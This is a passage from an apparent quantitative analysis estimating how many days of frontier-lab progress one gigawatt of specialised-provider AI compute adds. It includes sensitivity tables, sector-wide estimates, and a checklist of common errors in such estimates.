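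| Next milestones | 6 days later | 8.5 days sooner | 37 days (1.2 months) sooner |

In the high case, nobody else could have opened the site, and labs use all of its capacity. This might be true of one data centre but is unlikely to be true of a whole provider. In the low case, the provider mostly takes chips that a hyperscaler would have bought and rents them to banks and start-ups, so labs have less compute than they would have had without the provider.

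The middle value of a fits late 2026 better than late 2025. The earlier estimate for one large provider at the end of 2025 was 0.40, which would raise the gain to ten days, but some evidence points to a lower value. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, and quotes a Micron executive who had seen no comparable gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry. Buildings may still have been scarcer than chips, but if they weren't, a was closer to 0.1.

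### The same gigawatt in late 2026

In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Because newer chips do more per watt, that would give each lab roughly four times the compute it had a year earlier. If all five labs grew that much, their research compute would be about 12.3 million H100e, and the rise in the middle case would shrink to 0.8 per cent, or 2.2 days.

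This forecast covers only two labs, and the other three may have grown more slowly. World compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI grew at that rate, the five labs would have about 20 million H100e in total, and the gain would be 2.6 days.

Changing only the base is a little inconsistent. If the labs have 20 million H100e and the world has about 42 million (16 million times 2.6), the labs have close to half the total, so f₀ should rise from 0.4 to about 0.5. That lowers the gain to 1.8 days. But a gigawatt that opens in late 2026 will also hold newer chips. A gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200s provides 1.21 million H100e, which brings the gain back to 2.4 days. These corrections roughly cancel, and the inputs don't support an estimate more precise than about two days.

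H100e may understate how much the newer chips help labs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A lab could use the extra capacity to serve more customers with fewer chips, or to run more agents for its researchers.

One gigawatt will matter even less in 2027, when OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of its own. If that means 12, one gigawatt will be a twelfth of OpenAI's supply.

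### If one lab gets all of it

If the whole gain of 202,000 H100e went to OpenAI at the end of 2025, half of it would go to research. OpenAI's research compute was about 870,000 H100e, so the extra 101,000 would raise it by 11.6 per cent and bring the company's next milestone forward by 29 days. If OpenAI's compute were four times larger, the same gain would save 7.5 days. Anthropic, which has a smaller fleet and uses 60 per cent of it for research, would save 35 days at the end of 2025.

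A single lab can also gain more chips than the labs gain in total. In the middle case, labs use 459,000 of the provider's chips, instead of the 257,000 they would otherwise have used. If OpenAI rents all 459,000, rather than getting its usual 28 per cent of the 257,000, it gains about 386,000 chips and the other four labs lose about 184,000. OpenAI then moves 53 days ahead and the others fall 11 days behind. Whether the frontier advances sooner depends mostly on whether OpenAI was already in the lead.

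Specialised providers sign contracts like this. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years. The frontier share of that capacity is close to 1. At OpenAI's end-2025 ratio of H100e per megawatt, 457 megawatts comes to 419,000 H100e, though AMD's newer chips should provide more.

With a at 0.3, f₀ at 0.4 and the fourfold base, this contract would bring the five labs' milestones forward by 3.2 days, more than the middle-case gigawatt would, with less than half the power. But OpenAI wanted a lot of compute and would probably have rented much of it elsewhere. If labs would have used all the displaced chips anyway, f₀ is 1, only the additional 30 per cent contributes, and the gain falls to 1.3 days. A contract with a frontier lab is therefore good evidence about f, but it isn't enough to determine f₀.

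### The whole sector's yearly additions

Nobody seems to publish a figure for specialised providers' total AI compute, but it can't exceed 29 per cent of the world's supply, the share Epoch AI found outside the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025.

If the world's running compute grew from 16 million to about 42 million H100e in 2026, it added about 26 million. As a check, the running stock grew by about 10.7 million in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which gives 27 million. At most 29 per cent of the increase, or 7.4 million, belonged to companies other than the hyperscalers. Suppose specialised providers added half of that, 3.7 million. (The half is a guess.)

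For the whole sector in late 2026, a is 0.34. With f and f₀ both at 0.5, labs gain 17 per cent of the 3.7 million H100e, or 631,000, and use 316,000 of these for research. The labs' 10 million H100e of research compute already includes those 316,000, so they would otherwise have had 9.7 million. The increase in research compute is 3.3 per cent, or 8.4 days. Even at the ceiling of 7.4 million H100e, the gain would be 17 days.

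These days don't accumulate from year to year, because older additions become a smaller part of the labs' compute. If the sector's additions grow another 2.5-fold in 2027 while the labs' compute quadruples, that year's additions will be worth about five days. The figure would be higher if providers rented a larger share of their chips to labs.

Adding up separate estimates for each provider would understate their combined effect. When one provider disappears, the others can take over its sites, so the additional share for a single large provider is only 0.26. For the same 3.7 million H100e, the sum gives the labs 483,000 instead of 631,000, about a quarter too little.

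The conversion to months causes an error in the other direction. In the high case, one gigawatt is worth 1.2 months, so four separate estimates would add up to 4.8 months. But four gigawatts together raise research compute by 60 per cent, which is worth only 4.1 months, because each gigawatt adds to a larger base than the last. The error is small for rises of a few per cent.

### Which inputs matter most

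The table changes one input of the end-2025 middle case at a time and leaves the rest alone. A negative number is a delay.

| Input | Middle value | Values tried | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier share, f | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.75 | −3.2 to 17.9 |
| Labs' share under another owner, f₀ | 0.4 | 0.7 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 11.2 |
| Yearly growth of labs' compute | fourfold | fivefold to twofold | 7.4 to 17.1 |
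| Research share of extra chips, r | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 5.2 to 13.5 |
| Additional share, a | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 5.5 to 13.1 |
| H100e per gigawatt | 917,000 | 706,000 to 1.21 million | 6.6 to 11.2 |
| Research share of existing compute | 50% | 70% to 40% | 6.1 to 10.6 |
| Part of progress due to growth in compute | all | half to all | 4.3 to 8.5 |
| Labs' total compute | 6.1 million | 7.5 to 5.2 million | 7.0 to 10.0 |

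The frontier share matters most, and it is the only input here that changes whether the provider speeds the labs up or slows them down. The values tried for it are the two extremes for CoreWeave. With the other inputs at their middle values, the provider slows the labs down if they use less than 28 per cent of its chips.

The additional share, a, matters less than f, even though much of the argument about specialised providers concerns it. Labs would have used only 40 per cent of the displaced chips, so raising a by 0.1 adds 4 per cent of the gigawatt to their gain, whereas raising f by 0.1 adds 10 per cent.

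In practice f and f₀ probably move together, because a lab that wants chips badly will rent them from whoever has them. Nearly half of the gain in the middle estimate comes from assuming that labs use 50 per cent of the provider's chips but would have used only 40 per cent under another owner. If both shares are 40 per cent, the gain is 4.7 days instead of 8.5. The lower figure is more appropriate for readers who doubt that specialised providers favour labs.

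If the labs could grow only as fast as world capacity did in the past year, 2.6-fold, the gain would be 12 days.

All of these figures except those in the second-to-last row assume that progress depends entirely on growth in research compute. Whitfill and colleagues make the same assumption in their main model, which also rules out AI improving itself fast enough to make compute unimportant. Their version that includes human researchers lowers the gain to 7.7 days. If AI's help has doubled the pace of progress, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the gain is about 4.3 days.

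The range for the labs' total is calculated as if Epoch AI's errors for the five labs were independent. They are slightly correlated because the estimates share assumptions about chips, but uncertainty about the provider's customers matters more than a somewhat wider range would. Better data on Microsoft's use of CoreWeave would therefore improve the estimate more than a better count of the labs' chips.

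### Allowances for rivals and incentives

The gigawatt also gives compute to developers behind the frontier. In the middle case, it adds 275,000 H100e to the world's total. The five labs gain 202,000 of these, leaving 73,000 for everyone else, which increases the compute outside the labs by about 0.7 per cent. Earlier, we made up a fairly generous assumption that followers' published methods add 17 days of frontier progress a year. If 0.7 per cent more compute made followers 0.7 per cent more productive, the labs would gain about three more hours a year from them, which is small enough to ignore.

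Labs' decisions about how much compute to use for research could matter more. If the research share of their whole fleet fell from 50 to 48.4 per cent, the middle estimate of the gain would fall to zero. No direct evidence shows how far one gigawatt would move that share, up or down. An allowance of half a percentage point in either direction seems generous, since one gigawatt adds under 2 per cent to the world's running compute. It covers both the pressure from closer rivals and the temptation to let others pay for discoveries, and it gives the middle estimate a range of about 6 to 11 days.

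The allowance should shrink along with the direct effect in late 2026, because one gigawatt will be a smaller part of the market by then. The allowance should be larger for the whole sector. A fall of 1.6 percentage points in the labs' research share would cancel the benefit of a full year's additions, and an equal rise would double it. A shift that small would be almost impossible to detect in the labs' accounts.

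### Checking someone else's estimate

Most bad estimates go wrong in the inputs, usually by enough to change the answer several-fold. These are the things to look for:

- The estimate should say what would have happened without the provider. Counting everything that labs rent from the middle-case gigawatt as a gain gives 19 days instead of 8.5. Counting the entire gigawatt gives 37.
- It should use active power. Anthropic announced "up to 5 gigawatts" from Amazon in 2026, of which nearly one was due to be running by the end of the year. An estimate for 2026 that used the headline figure would be about five times too high. It is also worth checking whether a gigawatt means the whole site. If it does, and cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent to the computers' power, the middle gain is 6.6 days.
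- No chip should appear twice. Someone who adds Colossus 1's 280,000 H100e to Anthropic's total without subtracting them from SpaceXAI's would credit the labs with about 12 days of progress from a data centre that was already running for one of them.
- The research share should be the share of the extra chips. Downing's finding that most of Anthropic's compute goes to research describes its whole fleet. Using 73 per cent for the extra chips gives 12.4 days, while the third suggested by OpenAI's growth in 2025 gives 5.7. Some capacity may be impossible to move to research at all. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on cloud companies' own services, where the developer may not control the machines.
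- The provider's capacity and the labs' compute should be from the same date. If labs quadruple every year, dividing capacity that opens at the end of 2027 by their compute at the end of 2025 makes the percentage rise 16 times too large.
- A percentage rise in compute is not a percentage cut in waiting time. For a milestone two years away, taking off 3.3 per cent would suggest a gain of 24 days. The labs' own growth reduces this to eight and a half.
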